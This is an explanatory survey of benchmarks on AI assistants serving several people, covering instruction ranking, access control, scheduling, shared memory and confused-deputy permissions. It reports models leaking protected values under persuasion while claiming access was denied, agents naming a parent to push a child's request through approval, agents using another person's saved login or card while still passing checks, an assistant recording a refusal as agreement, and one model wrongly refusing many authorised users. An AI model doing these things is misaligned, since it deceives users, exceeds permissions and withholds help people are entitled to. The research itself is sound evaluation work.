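In a weighted sum, lower-ranked people can together outweigh someone above them. If Ana has a weight of 9 and Ben, Chloe and Dev have 4 each, their combined 12 exceeds her 9. For each person to prevail over everyone below, each weight must be larger than the sum of the weights below it, as with 8, 4, 2 and 1. Muses-Bench uses this strict version when instructions conflict, so a higher-ranked person wins no matter how many lower-ranked people disagree.

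### Three tasks

In the first task, the assistant follows instructions from people ranked from level 1 (an intern) to level 10 (a chief executive). In *selection*, it decides which requests to accept, given everyone's rank and a shared objective. Its F1 score balances the share of accepted requests that were acceptable against the share of acceptable requests that it accepted. In *execution*, the assistant writes a response under constraints that software can check, such as length and wording. Accuracy is the share of these constraints that the response meets. When requests conflict, only those of the highest-ranked people count.

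In the second task, the assistant guards a restricted resource and has a list of the people who may see it, regardless of rank. Some people who are not on the list try to persuade the assistant to give them access, over as many as ten rounds of conversation. *Privacy* is the share of unauthorised people who get nothing, and *utility* is the share of authorised people who get what they asked for.

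The third task is to schedule a meeting among participants played by another language model. In half of the 216 scenarios, the participants state their availability at the start, and in the other half the assistant has to ask. The assistant succeeds if the final time suits every required participant.

The table shows eight of the 26 models. The average is the mean of the five scores.

| Model | Selection | Execution | Privacy | Utility | Scheduling | Average |
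|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.5 | 57.9 | 96.7 | 64.4 | 33.1 | 62.9 |
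| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

Newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, have appeared since, so the table is a better guide to how the errors are distributed than to what the best assistants can do today. *Org-Agent*, by a separate team (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reran the benchmark and got a similar average for GPT-4o-mini (64.1). The newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 80.8.

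### Refusing everyone is not a swap

GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing but refused about 40% of the people it should have served. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served nearly everyone it should have, but also almost a quarter of the people it should have refused.

Suppose Ana and Ben are on the list and Chloe and Dev are not. An assistant that refuses everybody scores 100 for privacy and 0 for utility, and one that serves everybody scores the reverse. An assistant that swaps Ben with Chloe refuses Ben and serves Chloe, so it scores 50 on both. GPT-5.6 Sol lost points only on utility, so its wrongful refusals came mostly from excessive caution, not from swaps. It might have been unsure who was on the list and refused when in doubt, but it rarely acted on a mix-up between people.

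GPT-5.2's low score for selecting requests has a similar explanation. It accepted only 46% of the requests it should have accepted, which can happen without any confusion about who made them.

### One organiser in place of several participants

The scheduling control seems to favour binding most strongly. The researchers kept the participants' calendars and the list of required attendees, but let only one organiser talk to the assistant and answer questions using everybody's calendar. The table gives the success rates with several participants and then with one organiser.

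| Model | Availability stated at the start | Availability given when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% → 90% | 59% → 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% → 94% | 57% → 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% → 77% | 51% → 81% |
| Qwen3-30B | 69% → 90% | 71% → 86% |

Success rose by 15 to 32 points in all four models, although the constraints were the same. The researchers conclude that keeping track of separate people is the main difficulty. Having to ask for missing information also made the task harder, but by less. With one organiser, it lowered success by 4 to 17 points in three of the models and did not lower it in GPT-4o-mini.

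The result shows that several independent speakers make scheduling harder. It is weaker evidence that assistants attribute one person's information to another, because such a swap often doesn't change the answer to a scheduling problem. Suppose Ana can meet on Monday or Tuesday and Ben on Tuesday or Wednesday. An assistant that swaps their calendars will still choose Tuesday, since the times that suit everyone don't depend on whose calendar is whose.

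Swapping two people's calendars matters if one of them is optional. If Chloe is optional and free only on Wednesday, an assistant that swaps her calendar with Ana's will choose Wednesday, when Ana is busy. A swap can also matter when someone's availability changes, or when the assistant needs to know who hasn't answered yet. But many of the failures in this task must have other causes.

The organiser also changed the conversation, because it only reports what the calendars contain, while participants make counteroffers, hold out for the slots they prefer and answer at different times. The way the simulated people talk can have a large effect. When the researchers used GPT-4o-mini instead of DeepSeek-V3 to play the participants, with the same calendars and number of people, success fell by 3 to 28 points in the three models they tested.

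A more direct test would be to stop the conversation just before the final decision and ask the assistant when each person can meet, which would show whether it had swapped two people's calendars.

### A refusal recorded as agreement

One transcript nearly provides that test. Llama 3 70B was arranging a meeting for six people and asked two of them, Oliver and Rupert, whether they could move to Wednesday at 10:30. Oliver offered Wednesday at 11:00 or 13:00 instead. Rupert said he couldn't do 10:30 because of critical system maintenance, and that only 11:00 or 14:00 would work that day. The other four were happy with 10:30.

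The assistant announced a consensus on 10:30. It told Rupert it understood about the maintenance, "but we've managed to find a time that works for you as well", and listed all six people as attending. But Oliver and Rupert had both offered 11:00, so the assistant only had to ask the other four about that time.

The assistant attributed the maintenance constraint to Rupert and no one else, and mentioned the maintenance in the same message that overrode it, but it recorded his refusal as a yes. It may have made a one-sided error, replacing Rupert's refusal with the others' agreement, or it may have rushed to finish. The researchers favour the second explanation, which they call "premature commitment".

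Zhuang and colleagues describe a similar failure. An assistant chose Wednesday at 15:00, which most participants supported, although Eve, who had to be there, had repeatedly said she couldn't attend. In both cases, the assistant went with the majority when the task required everyone's consent. Two transcripts are too few to show how common this is, but they suggest a fault in how the assistant combines people's answers rather than in how it remembers them.

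### Larger groups

In Muses-Bench, scheduling success fell and conversations got longer as groups grew from 2 to 20 people. Zhuang and colleagues found that with each added person, GPT-4o-mini's performance fell by an average of 4.6 points in scheduling, 1.8 in selecting requests and 1.3 in executing them. At that rate, scheduling success would be about 37 points lower for a meeting of ten than for a meeting of two.

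This looks like the effect of load in the experiments on people and on word lists, but the scheduling score would fall even if the assistant never confused one person with another. If it respects each required person's calendar 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will succeed in 81% of meetings for two and 35% of meetings for ten. The score for executing instructions is less affected because it is the share of constraints met and doesn't require a perfect response, and it fell much more slowly.

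In *μ-Bench*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in spoken conversation. They tested 13 voice agents with groups of simulated people who had their own goals and permissions and reacted to what the agent said. An agent passed only if it dealt correctly with every request and broke no privacy rule. The best scored 65% when the tasks involved tools and 62% when they didn't, and no open model reached 20%. Each scenario had one version with two or three people and another with four to seven. The capable agents consistently scored lower with the larger groups, which give an agent more ways to fail.

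In one experiment, Lin and colleagues separated overlapping remarks so that the open model MiniCPM-o 4.5 heard them one after another, and added cues about who was speaking and what was meant. The model's success rate rose from 19% to 31%, so most of its failures remained even when it no longer had to recognise the voices.

### Taking away the other requests

If conflicting instructions cause binding errors, a model should do better when it sees only one person's request. When the requests in a scenario agreed, Muses-Bench kept only one person. When they conflicted, it presented each of the highest-ranked people's requests separately. The table shows execution accuracy first with the group and then with one person alone.

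| Model | Requests agree | Requests conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.9% → 87.3% | 73.6% → 66.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4% → 86.4% | 77.3% → 77.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.3% → 61.0% | 49.7% → 55.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.0% → 66.9% | 60.2% → 71.2% |

Only GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B improved, and only when requests conflicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 7 points (95% interval 2.6 to 11.6), perhaps because the other requests had supplied useful context.

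Binding errors can explain only some of the missed constraints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still missed a third of them when it had a single request and nobody to confuse with anyone else. Qwen3-30B missed 40% in the group and 29% with a single request, so the other people's requests account for a little over a quarter of what it missed in the group. For GPT-4o-mini, the same calculation gives about an eighth. These are net figures, so they could undercount swaps between people if removing the other requests also caused new errors.

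The table also suggests that comparing accuracy on conflicting and agreeing requests may overstate the effect of conflict, because the two sets contain different requests. Nearly every model in the benchmark was less accurate on the conflicting set. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, fell from 86% to 62%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 17 points lower on the conflicting set than on the agreeing set in the group, and 21 points lower alone, when no conflict remained. For this model, the constraints in the conflicting set seem to be harder in themselves. Qwen3-30B scored 9 points lower on the conflicting set in the group but 4 points higher alone, so conflict does seem to be the problem for that model.

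### What other people's presence does to privacy

The researchers also reran the access task with only one person speaking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked less when it faced a single unauthorised person, while the other three models leaked more. All four served authorised people better when nobody else was there.

Adding a model's privacy and utility scores and subtracting 100 shows whether it got better at telling people apart or just grants more requests. An assistant that ignores names and grants 60% of all requests would score 40 for privacy and 60 for utility, which gives 0, while one that tells people apart perfectly would get 100.

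| Model | Privacy, group → alone | Utility, group → alone | Discrimination, group → alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.3 → 89.6 | 97.4 → 100.0 | 75.7 → 89.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 → 68.1 | 60.3 → 99.5 | 60.3 → 67.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2 → 94.0 | 55.1 → 63.4 | 53.3 → 57.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 96.9 → 88.5 | 89.6 → 98.8 | 86.5 → 87.3 |

When the models dealt with people one at a time, GPT-5.2 changed most on the two separate scores, but its ability to tell authorised from unauthorised people improved by only 7 points. The presence of others had mainly made it less likely to serve anyone. Qwen3-30B hardly changed in this respect. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much better at telling the two groups apart, as a binding account would predict.

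In its first reply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 protected the resource from 98.6% of unauthorised people, so at that point it could match names to the list. Over the conversation, its privacy score fell by 20 points with others present and by 7 points without them. Even this model may have given way to repeated pressure, which is stronger when several people take part, rather than losing track of who was who.

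A model can give in to a request without being confused about the person making it. In one conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an unauthorised request and later, after more persuasion, gave out the protected value while still telling the person that access was not permitted. The models also seem to have had no trouble reading the speakers' names, since both scores changed little across three different formats for marking the speaker.

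### Job titles and stated rank

Job titles may also affect whom a model treats as being in charge. To test this, the researchers put a job title next to each person's authority level. In one version, the titles matched the authority levels. In the other, the person with the most junior title, usually an intern or a junior employee, had the highest authority, and the prompt explained that authority depended on who owned the task.

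Three of the four models did equally well in both versions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 70.3% to 63.6%. It apparently relied partly on the titles, treating a more senior colleague as the one with the highest authority. This could be a true binding error, in which a strong association displaces the stated pairing. The experiments with propositional probes found something similar when people's occupations went against stereotype. But the model might instead have represented the intern's authority and discounted it as implausible, which would be a matter of judgement.

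### Is "authority/constraint binding" the right name?

The researchers sort the failures into four types. One type, "authority/constraint binding", covers cases where requests conflict and the model fails to carry out a constraint set by a highest-ranked person. In 368 conflict scenarios, they count 121 such failures from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 95 from GPT-5.2 and 40 from Gemini 3 Pro.

The category "authority/constraint binding" includes failures that are not binding errors. Suppose Ana has the highest rank and asks for at most 100 words, while Ben asks for at least 300. An assistant that writes 320 words may have mixed up their ranks, but one that writes 104 words clearly followed Ana and counted badly. Both responses fall into this category. The label is not justified for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did no better with a single request. It is more plausible for Qwen3-30B, which did better with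 a single request. Adding a list of everyone's identity and rank also clearly helped Qwen3-30B, but none of the other three models.

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, offer a finer division of such failures. They gave models instructions from a high-priority source and a conflicting request from a lower one, with ordinary conversation in between. When a response followed the wrong instruction, they read the model's written reasoning to find the earliest step that had failed:

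1. The model overlooked or misstated an instruction.
2. It noticed the instructions but decided wrongly which of them applied.
3. It decided correctly and then wrote something else.

Binding errors, such as crediting an instruction to the wrong source, are failures of the second step, as are missed conflicts and misapplied rules. The step that failed most often varied. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to follow formatting rules, its failures were mostly wrong decisions if the conflicting instructions were close together. As the conversation between them grew longer, it more often overlooked one of the instructions. In tests about protecting information, Claude Sonnet 4.6's most common failure was reaching the right decision but not carrying it out. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model computes, but it is better evidence than the response alone.

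Kariyappa and Suh also asked a version of the separate question that distinguishes a swap from poor judgement. A system instruction told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, and the final message asked for French. The model followed the system instruction 62% of the time when there was one exchange in between, and never when there were eight. Yet when asked only to check whether the latest message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it was almost always right, so it still had the information about which instruction came from where.

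### When the rank is attached to the instruction

In Muses-Bench, the assistant has to connect each request to a person and that person to a rank. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the need for this in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*. They wrapped each instruction in a tag with its own priority number and told the models that lower numbers take priority. This should have made the task easy if the difficulty lay in remembering each person's rank.

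The best of the 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the 853 tasks. To pass a task, a model had to satisfy every winning instruction, so small error rates compound. The coding tasks had an average of six winning style instructions, and a model that handled each correctly 90% of the time would pass only about 53% of them. But when the researchers kept the number of winning instructions fixed and added more priority levels and conflicts, accuracy fell by 7 to 24 points. Models therefore have trouble comparing ranks even when each rank appears right beside its instruction.

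More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks from 15.5% with none to 60.9% with a lot. Working through conflicts one at a time may help a model both link each number to its instruction and compare the numbers, so the improvement alone doesn't rule out binding as a source of the errors.

The order of the requests may also cause errors. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models pairs of conflicting instructions. When both instructions were in the same message, models followed the first in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either one. When the instructions came in separate messages, that share was only 23 to 63%. Muses-Bench's instruction task puts everyone's requests in a single message, so a model that favors the first instruction would fail Ana whenever Ben's request came first, even if it had correctly identified that Ana outranked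 Ben. Shuffling the requests in each scenario would show how much of the error comes from their order.

### Errors that do involve the wrong person

Smaller models probably lose track of people. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants in workplace chats with teams of 20. Each assistant spoke for one employee and had notes about that employee's preferences and private circumstances. The study compared replies that only one colleague would see with replies the whole group would see. In both cases, the prompt specified who should not learn the private information. GPT-5.5 revealed it in 14% of replies to one colleague and 27% of replies to the group, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10% and 23%. Llama 3.1 8B revealed it in about 60% of both.

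They then gave the models four questions about 200 of the conversations, from easy to hard:

- who is taking part
- who already knows the private information
- whether a particular person should learn it
- whether the whole group should

They attributed each leak to the easiest question that the model got wrong. The two 8-billion-parameter Llama models mostly failed to identify the participants. The Qwen3 models reason before answering, and the larger ones did better at this. Most of the Qwen3 models' attributed leaks came from misjudging what a particular person should know. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly either failed on the question about the group or answered all four questions correctly and leaked anyway.

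This method probably overstates how many leaks are caused by simple errors. If a model misidentifies the participants in 60% of all conversations, about 60% of its leaks will be attributed to that error even if the two are unrelated. Ruzzetti and colleagues would need to compare conversations with and without leaks to rule this out. The problem doesn't affect the finding about the strongest models in the same way, because many of their leaks involved no simple error.

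Of these benchmarks, *μ-Bench* provides the most direct record of binding errors, in its tool calls. An agent that changes a booking or a household setting must state on whose behalf it is acting, and software checks that person's permissions. An agent can reach the right final result and still name the wrong person. For instance, a child in a car asks for a detour to a park, which needs a parent's approval. If the agent requests the new route in the parent's name, the software will allow the change.

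Lin and colleagues therefore report a second, stricter score that excludes sessions with unauthorised or misattributed calls. A misattributed call may not mean that the agent confused two people, though it looks that way in the log. The agent may have known that the child was asking and used the parent's name because it expected the call to fail otherwise.

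## Agent memory built from group conversations

In Muses-Bench, everything the assistant needed was in one conversation. An assistant that works with a team for months collects more messages than its context window can hold, so the harness keeps a long-term memory outside the model and adds a few entries to the prompt when someone asks a question. If an entry no longer identifies its owner by then, the model may have no way to tell whose it was.

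### Four places to lose an owner

Most memory software works in four steps. It extracts short facts from messages, stores them, merges new facts with older ones on the same subject, and retrieves the entries that best match a later question. Suppose Ben tells the shared assistant that he wants his reports as spreadsheets, and a week later Ana says she wants hers as PDFs. Each step can lose track of whose preference is whose:

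1. **Extraction.** The software records "User wants reports as PDFs" and leaves out Ana's name.
2. **Storage.** It files both preferences in one profile, as if they described the same person.
3. **Merging.** It assumes that this one user has had a change of mind, so Ana's preference overwrites Ben's.
4. **Retrieval.** The memory holds both preferences under the right names, but Ana has discussed report formats more often, so a search for Ben's next report finds only her entries.

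In each case, Ben may get a PDF. A better search could fix the fourth error, because Ben's preference is still in the memory. After the third error, his preference is gone, so no search or model can recover it from the memory.

Owolabi (2026) reports in *SocialMemBench* that an early version of the code for testing the memory system Mem0 stored entries such as "User likes X" without the speaker's name. Owolabi fixed this before the evaluation. When extracting facts, a system can also confuse the speaker with the person the fact is about. If Ben says that Ana hates phone calls, the system may record that Ben hates them.

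### Questions that depend on who asks

In *GroupMemBench*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested memory systems on simulated workplace chats, with 30,000 messages each for technology, finance, healthcare and manufacturing. A program planned the projects, divided them into topics and dated phases, and gave each participant a role, a tone, a writing style and a level of expertise. It then chose who would write each message and which earlier message each reply would answer. GPT-5 wrote the text, with up to 50 recent messages from the same phase as context. About a quarter of the replies had to disagree with an earlier point, and about 5% of all messages contained a deliberate mistake. The teams in the chats also reversed 352 earlier decisions.

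Each question comes from a particular participant, because the right answer can depend on who is asking. "What did I promise to finish?" has a different answer for each person. Even a single word can change its meaning, since "token" is a piece of text to someone who works on language models and a login credential to someone who designs security systems. There are six types of question:

- *Multi-hop* questions require combining messages from different places.
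- *Knowledge update* questions concern a decision that the team later changed. They may ask for the current decision, the previous one or the reason for the change.
- *Term ambiguity* questions use the asker's vocabulary, while the message with the answer uses the vocabulary of another role.
- *User-implicit* questions say "I" or "my", so the system has to use the asker's identity.
- *Temporal* questions depend on dates or on phrases such as "by this Friday".
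- *Abstention* questions ask for something that nobody mentioned, so the system should say it doesn't know.

### Keyword search beats most memory systems

Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems with three methods that search the messages or an index built from them. The simplest of these methods, BM25, ranks messages by how many of the question's words they contain and gives rare words more weight. GPT-4o-mini built the memories, and GPT-5 answered the questions from what each system retrieved. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

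| System | Multi-hop | Update | Term | "I" | Temporal | Abstention | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | 42.3 | 17.8 | 37.7 | 40.8 | 54.9 | 77.1 | 46.0 |
| BM25 | 40.1 | 25.2 | 14.2 | 40.8 | 54.9 | 78.0 | 43.2 |
| HippoRAG | 39.6 | 27.1 | 30.2 | 42.9 | 29.6 | 75.2 | 39.7 |
| Search by meaning | 36.3 | 23.4 | 21.7 | 46.9 | 32.7 | 75.2 | 38.0 |
| A-Mem | 35.2 | 22.4 | 26.4 | 46.9 | 23.5 | 67.9 | 35.1 |
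| MemGPT | 22.5 | 17.8 | 20.8 | 28.6 | 12.4 | 78.0 | 28.2 |
| Mem0 | 22.0 | 4.7 | 11.3 | 20.4 | 16.7 | 82.6 | 25.7 |
| GraphRAG | 12.1 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 14.3 | 5.6 | 67.0 | 20.6 |

These percentages are based on 715 questions, and Hindsight answered 20 more of them correctly than BM25 did. BM25 did better in the technology chats, scoring 46.0% to Hindsight's 41.8%. Building Hindsight's memory cost an average of $32 per field, while building BM25's index cost almost nothing.

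The averages make systems that find very little look better than they are. An assistant that always said it didn't know would be right on all 109 abstention questions and score 15% overall. Excluding those questions, Hindsight scored 40%, BM25 37% and Mem0 16%.

Mem0 answered only 5 of the 107 questions about changed decisions correctly (4.67%). It is supposed to update or delete an old fact when a new one replaces it. Yang and colleagues found that in these chats it kept the obsolete statement and added the new one, without using the speaker's identity to reconcile them. If a deadline moves from 20 to 27 June, the memory contains both dates. This is the opposite of the merging error in the example, where a preference that should have stayed was overwritten.

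Keeping both versions can't fully explain the errors, because an answering model that saw both dates and picked one at random would be right about half the time. In most cases, the useful statement probably never reached the model or had lost its details during extraction. Some of these errors are also out-of-date answers rather than swaps. A deadline belongs to a project, so giving the old date is an error like those in the experiments on updates within a single context.

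### Why the scores are not everyday error rates

Yang and colleagues kept a question only if a baseline system that searched the messages failed to answer it. When the baseline succeeded, a language model rewrote the question to make it harder and the baseline tried again. This makes the test demanding, but its scores don't show how well systems do on ordinary questions. Suppose a baseline can answer 90 of 100 everyday questions and only the other ten enter the test. A system that can answer those 90 and four of the ten would score 40% on the test but get 94% of the everyday questions right. The filter may also distort the ranking by penalising systems that make the same mistakes as the baseline.

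The conversations are synthetic as well. On most measures of quality, GPT-5 gave them scores close to those of a month of real group chats, but GPT-5 had also written them. Real colleagues may refer to things nobody wrote down, or repeat an important decision so often that any search would find it.

An outdated extraction model does not seem to explain the low scores. In *SpeakerMem-R1*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and then GPT-5.6-luna, using each model to build the memories and answer the questions. The set had grown to 745 questions because it included more abstention questions. Mem0 scored 22% with the first model and 20% with the second, while BM25 scored 45% and 46%. On changed decisions, Mem0 got 6 of 107 questions right with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and only one with GPT-5.6-luna.

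### Lost owner or failed search?

Yang and colleagues sorted errors by whether the system had retrieved the message that contained the answer. Depending on the system, it failed to retrieve that message on 41 to 79% of questions, and retrieved it but still answered wrongly on 7 to 24%. Most errors therefore arose during retrieval. But these retrieval errors include both ordinary search failures and failures to track whose information is needed. For example, when Ben asks about his own plans, a system that doesn't account for who is asking may retrieve Ana's message instead of his.

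One question that they traced through all eight systems shows the difference. A compliance officer asked which teams had to agree on formatting rules for a certain plan. The answer, Finance and Data Engineering, was in a message the officer had written. BM25 and the search by meaning both found that message. Hindsight had rewritten it but kept the officer's identity together with the request and the two teams, so it also led to the right answer. The other five systems failed in different ways:

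| System | What it retrieved | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | mostly bare topic labels, without the request | three groups of teams, none of them right |
| A-Mem | three posts by a data analyst | none |
| HippoRAG | similar requests by other people | the right teams, plus others |
| MemGPT | posts by two other people | the right teams, plus five others |
| GraphRAG | a summary of a whole subject area | the right teams, plus QA |

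HippoRAG and MemGPT made something close to a binding error, because they led the model to combine other people's statements with the officer's needs. GraphRAG may have done the same, but its summary no longer showed who had said what. Mem0's answer was a guess, and A-Mem failed to find the message. One example can't show how common each kind of error is.

Term ambiguity is a different problem. In almost every case, fewer than 40% of a system's answers were correct even when it had retrieved the right message. The model may have given a word the meaning it has for someone in another role, which would be a kind of swap. It may also have missed that two words referred to the same thing, which would not be a swap.

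Owolabi's benchmark provides more direct evidence about ownership. It has 1,031 questions about simulated families, friends and clubs, including 80 that ask who expressed a certain view or mention similar remarks by two people. On these 80, four memory systems scored between 25 and 46%, while a search of the original messages scored 82%. Owolabi then built Subject-Mem, which extracts facts but stores each one under the person it is about. With the same answering model, it scored 78%. This suggests that a system can extract facts without losing track of whose they are. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of storing the owner's name, because Subject-Mem also extracts and searches for facts differently from the four systems.

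*Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of recording whom each entry in an agent's memory concerns. The agents worked in AppWorld, a simulation with 99 users whose accounts an agent can log in to and change. In the agent's memory, the researchers replaced the user's login for one app with another person's working login. One version of the entry described an earlier session that had used this username and password. The other version added the name of the person the session was for, and the user's own entries also carried a name. Agents acted in the other person's account in 92 of 305 runs without the names, but in only one run with them. Both versions gave the model the same login, so a failed memory search cannot explain the difference.

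The memory also has to name the right owner. When it wrongly listed the user as the owner of the other person's login, DeepSeek used the login in 13 of 35 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19. An extraction error can therefore lead an agent to act in the wrong account. Task scores may not reveal the use of someone else's account or card. In one run, DeepSeek ignored a label at the end of an entry, bought earbuds with another person's saved card and passed all nine of the task's checks.

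So and colleagues designed this as a stress test, and the error was much rarer under more natural conditions. When they pooled all the users' logins, a search found another user's login for 85% of the apps the tasks required, but agents used another person's account in at most 3 of 60 runs. Misuse became common mainly when the user's own login was missing and a single login from someone else looked like the user's record.

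Labels may give less protection when the entry is a preference. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for agents to share what they had learned. Both shared general advice about how to do a task, but one retrieved only the current user's preferences, while the other also retrieved other people's, labelled with their source and marked as hints. Agents that retrieved only the current user's preferences did better on average with all four models tested, by 0.2 to 3.2 percentage points on delivery, shopping and travel tasks and by 1.3 to 7.6 points on coding. Some of the gap may come from clutter in the prompt rather than from agents applying the wrong person's preference.

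### Separate records for people and the group

Zheng and colleagues designed SpeakerMem-R1 to preserve ownership at every step. It keeps every original message with its speaker, time and channel. Alongside these, a language model called the Writer maintains four kinds of short record:

- a person's own facts, views and habits
- what others say or believe about that person
- events and decisions that involve several people
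- the group's norms, shared views and exceptions to them

Each record has one field for its *source*, the person who said it, and another for its *owner*, the person or group it is about. If Ana says that Ben has agreed to a plan, Ana is the source and Ben is the owner. If Ana announces a decision for the team, the group is the owner. An update adds a new record linked to the old one, so the software can retrieve either the latest state or the whole history. When asked what everyone thinks, the software retrieves a row for every member, including an empty one for anyone without a relevant record.

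The researchers also trained a small model to be the Writer. Part of its reward measures how closely its records match a set of reference records, separately for each owner. A record earns no credit if it has the wrong owner or source. If F is the score for one owner, the combined score is

score = 0.8 × (average F) + 0.2 × (lowest F)

If four owners score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.7 but the combined score is 0.58. The Writer therefore loses reward for keeping poor records for a quiet colleague, even if its other records are good. The full training, which also rewarded correct final answers, raised accuracy on 305 questions from 57% to 68%. A much larger Writer reached 71%.

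Zheng and colleagues tested the whole system on GroupMemBench, SocialMemBench and EverMemBench, a set of 2,400 questions about workplace conversations. The table compares the system's accuracy with that of the best rival memory or search method.

| Benchmark | Best rival, DeepSeek | SpeakerMem-R1, DeepSeek | Best rival, GPT-5.6-luna | SpeakerMem-R1, GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupMemBench | 44.6% | 47.9% | 46.2% | 42.7% |
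| SocialMemBench | 56.8% | 69.2% | 61.3% | 64.4% |
| EverMemBench | 52.5% | 61.9% | 57.6% | 60.0% |

The headline gains of 3.3, 12.4 and 9.4 points come from the DeepSeek runs. With GPT-5.6-luna, SpeakerMem-R1 scored below BM25 on GroupMemBench and gained only about 3 and 2 points on the other two benchmarks. The 69.2% score comes from a version without an optional second search. With that search, the score was 64.9%, though the search gave the best results on the other two benchmarks.

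On GroupMemBench, SpeakerMem-R1's clearest gain over BM25 was on the 106 questions about terms whose meaning depends on a person's role. It answered 33 correctly with DeepSeek and 41 with GPT-5.6-luna, about twice as many as BM25 with each model. On the 49 questions that contain "I" or "my", where ownership should matter most, it did little better than BM25. It answered 25 correctly with DeepSeek, compared with 23 for BM25, and both answered 24 correctly with GPT-5.6-luna. SpeakerMem-R1 also gave answers to unanswerable questions more often than BM25 did.

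Much of its accuracy depends on the original messages. Removing them lowered accuracy by 15 to 27 points, depending on the benchmark. Removing all the derived records lowered it by 6 to 14 points, and removing only the group records lowered it by 4 to 6.

SpeakerMem-R1 keeps separate group records, but it scored about 70% on SocialMemBench's questions about group decisions, while A-Mem scored 77%. Its design also reserves a row for each person, yet it got at most two of 22 questions about every member's position completely right. A model given the whole conversation got only four completely right.

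Zheng and colleagues describe several typical errors on these benchmarks. One is to record a minority view as the whole group's conclusion, as when Ana objects to a launch date and the memory records that the team objects. Another is to record Ana's opinion of Ben as Ben's own opinion. They did not count these errors, so it is unclear how often SpeakerMem-R1 still makes them. Each derived record links to the messages behind it, so researchers could estimate the rate by checking the owner and source of a random sample of records.

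## Storing identities and permissions outside the model

SpeakerMem-R1 records who owns each memory, but the model still has to follow those labels. Other designs also use ordinary software to control what each person may see or do, regardless of the model's output.

### A program with two sources of authority

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, kept statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff allowed it to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

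Hardy calls such a program a *confused deputy* because it uses one party's authority to carry out another's request. The compiler had the staff's authority to write its statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which it was using. Engineers added a command for switching between the two, but some programs turned out to need more than two authorities.

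Hardy's remedy is a *capability*, a token that identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. In the original system, the name of the output file came from the user and the permission to write to it came from the staff. With capabilities, the user must hand over a capability for the file instead of a name, so the name and the permission both come from the user. A user with no right to the billing file has no such capability to hand over.

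A shared assistant can easily become a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Suppose the assistant has its own account, which can read payroll, deploy code, approve spending and delete records. Ben asks it to delete last year's records. The database checks the assistant's account, which has permission, and deletes them. Even if a permissions table correctly lists only Dev as allowed to delete records, nothing has checked Ben's request against it.

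In a capability system, the harness would attach to each message only the capabilities its sender holds. Ben's message would come with a capability for deployment. The assistant might still confuse Ben with Dev or give in to an urgent tone, but it couldn't delete anything.

This works only if the harness keeps different people's capabilities apart. An assistant that holds both Ben's and Dev's has to choose between them, which is the original binding problem. The logins in the experiments by So and colleagues worked much like capabilities, because anyone who held one could use it. When a memory presented another person's login as the user's own, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 each used it in 31 of 35 runs. Adding an instruction to use a stored login only if it belonged to the requester reduced this to 13 runs for DeepSeek and 25 for Sonnet. Of the storage methods compared, only a separate store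 for each user kept other people's logins out of the prompt entirely.

### A separate view for each user

*Harness-MU*, from June 2026, separates users within a conversation. It has four parts:

1. The *Gatekeeper*, which is ordinary code, makes a permission record for each user from the organisation's stated policy.
2. The *Mediator*, a language model, turns these records into a plan for each user, such as granting a request or declining it and offering other help. It may not change who is authorised.
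3. The *Workers* are separate model calls, one for each user. Each receives that user's request and plan, but not the other users' conversations.
4. The *ComplianceChecker*, also ordinary code, examines every reply before the user sees it. If a reply contains protected text that the user may not see, the checker replaces it with a fixed refusal.

When the task is to follow instructions, the checker instead tests requirements such as length and wording, and sends any failures back for revision.

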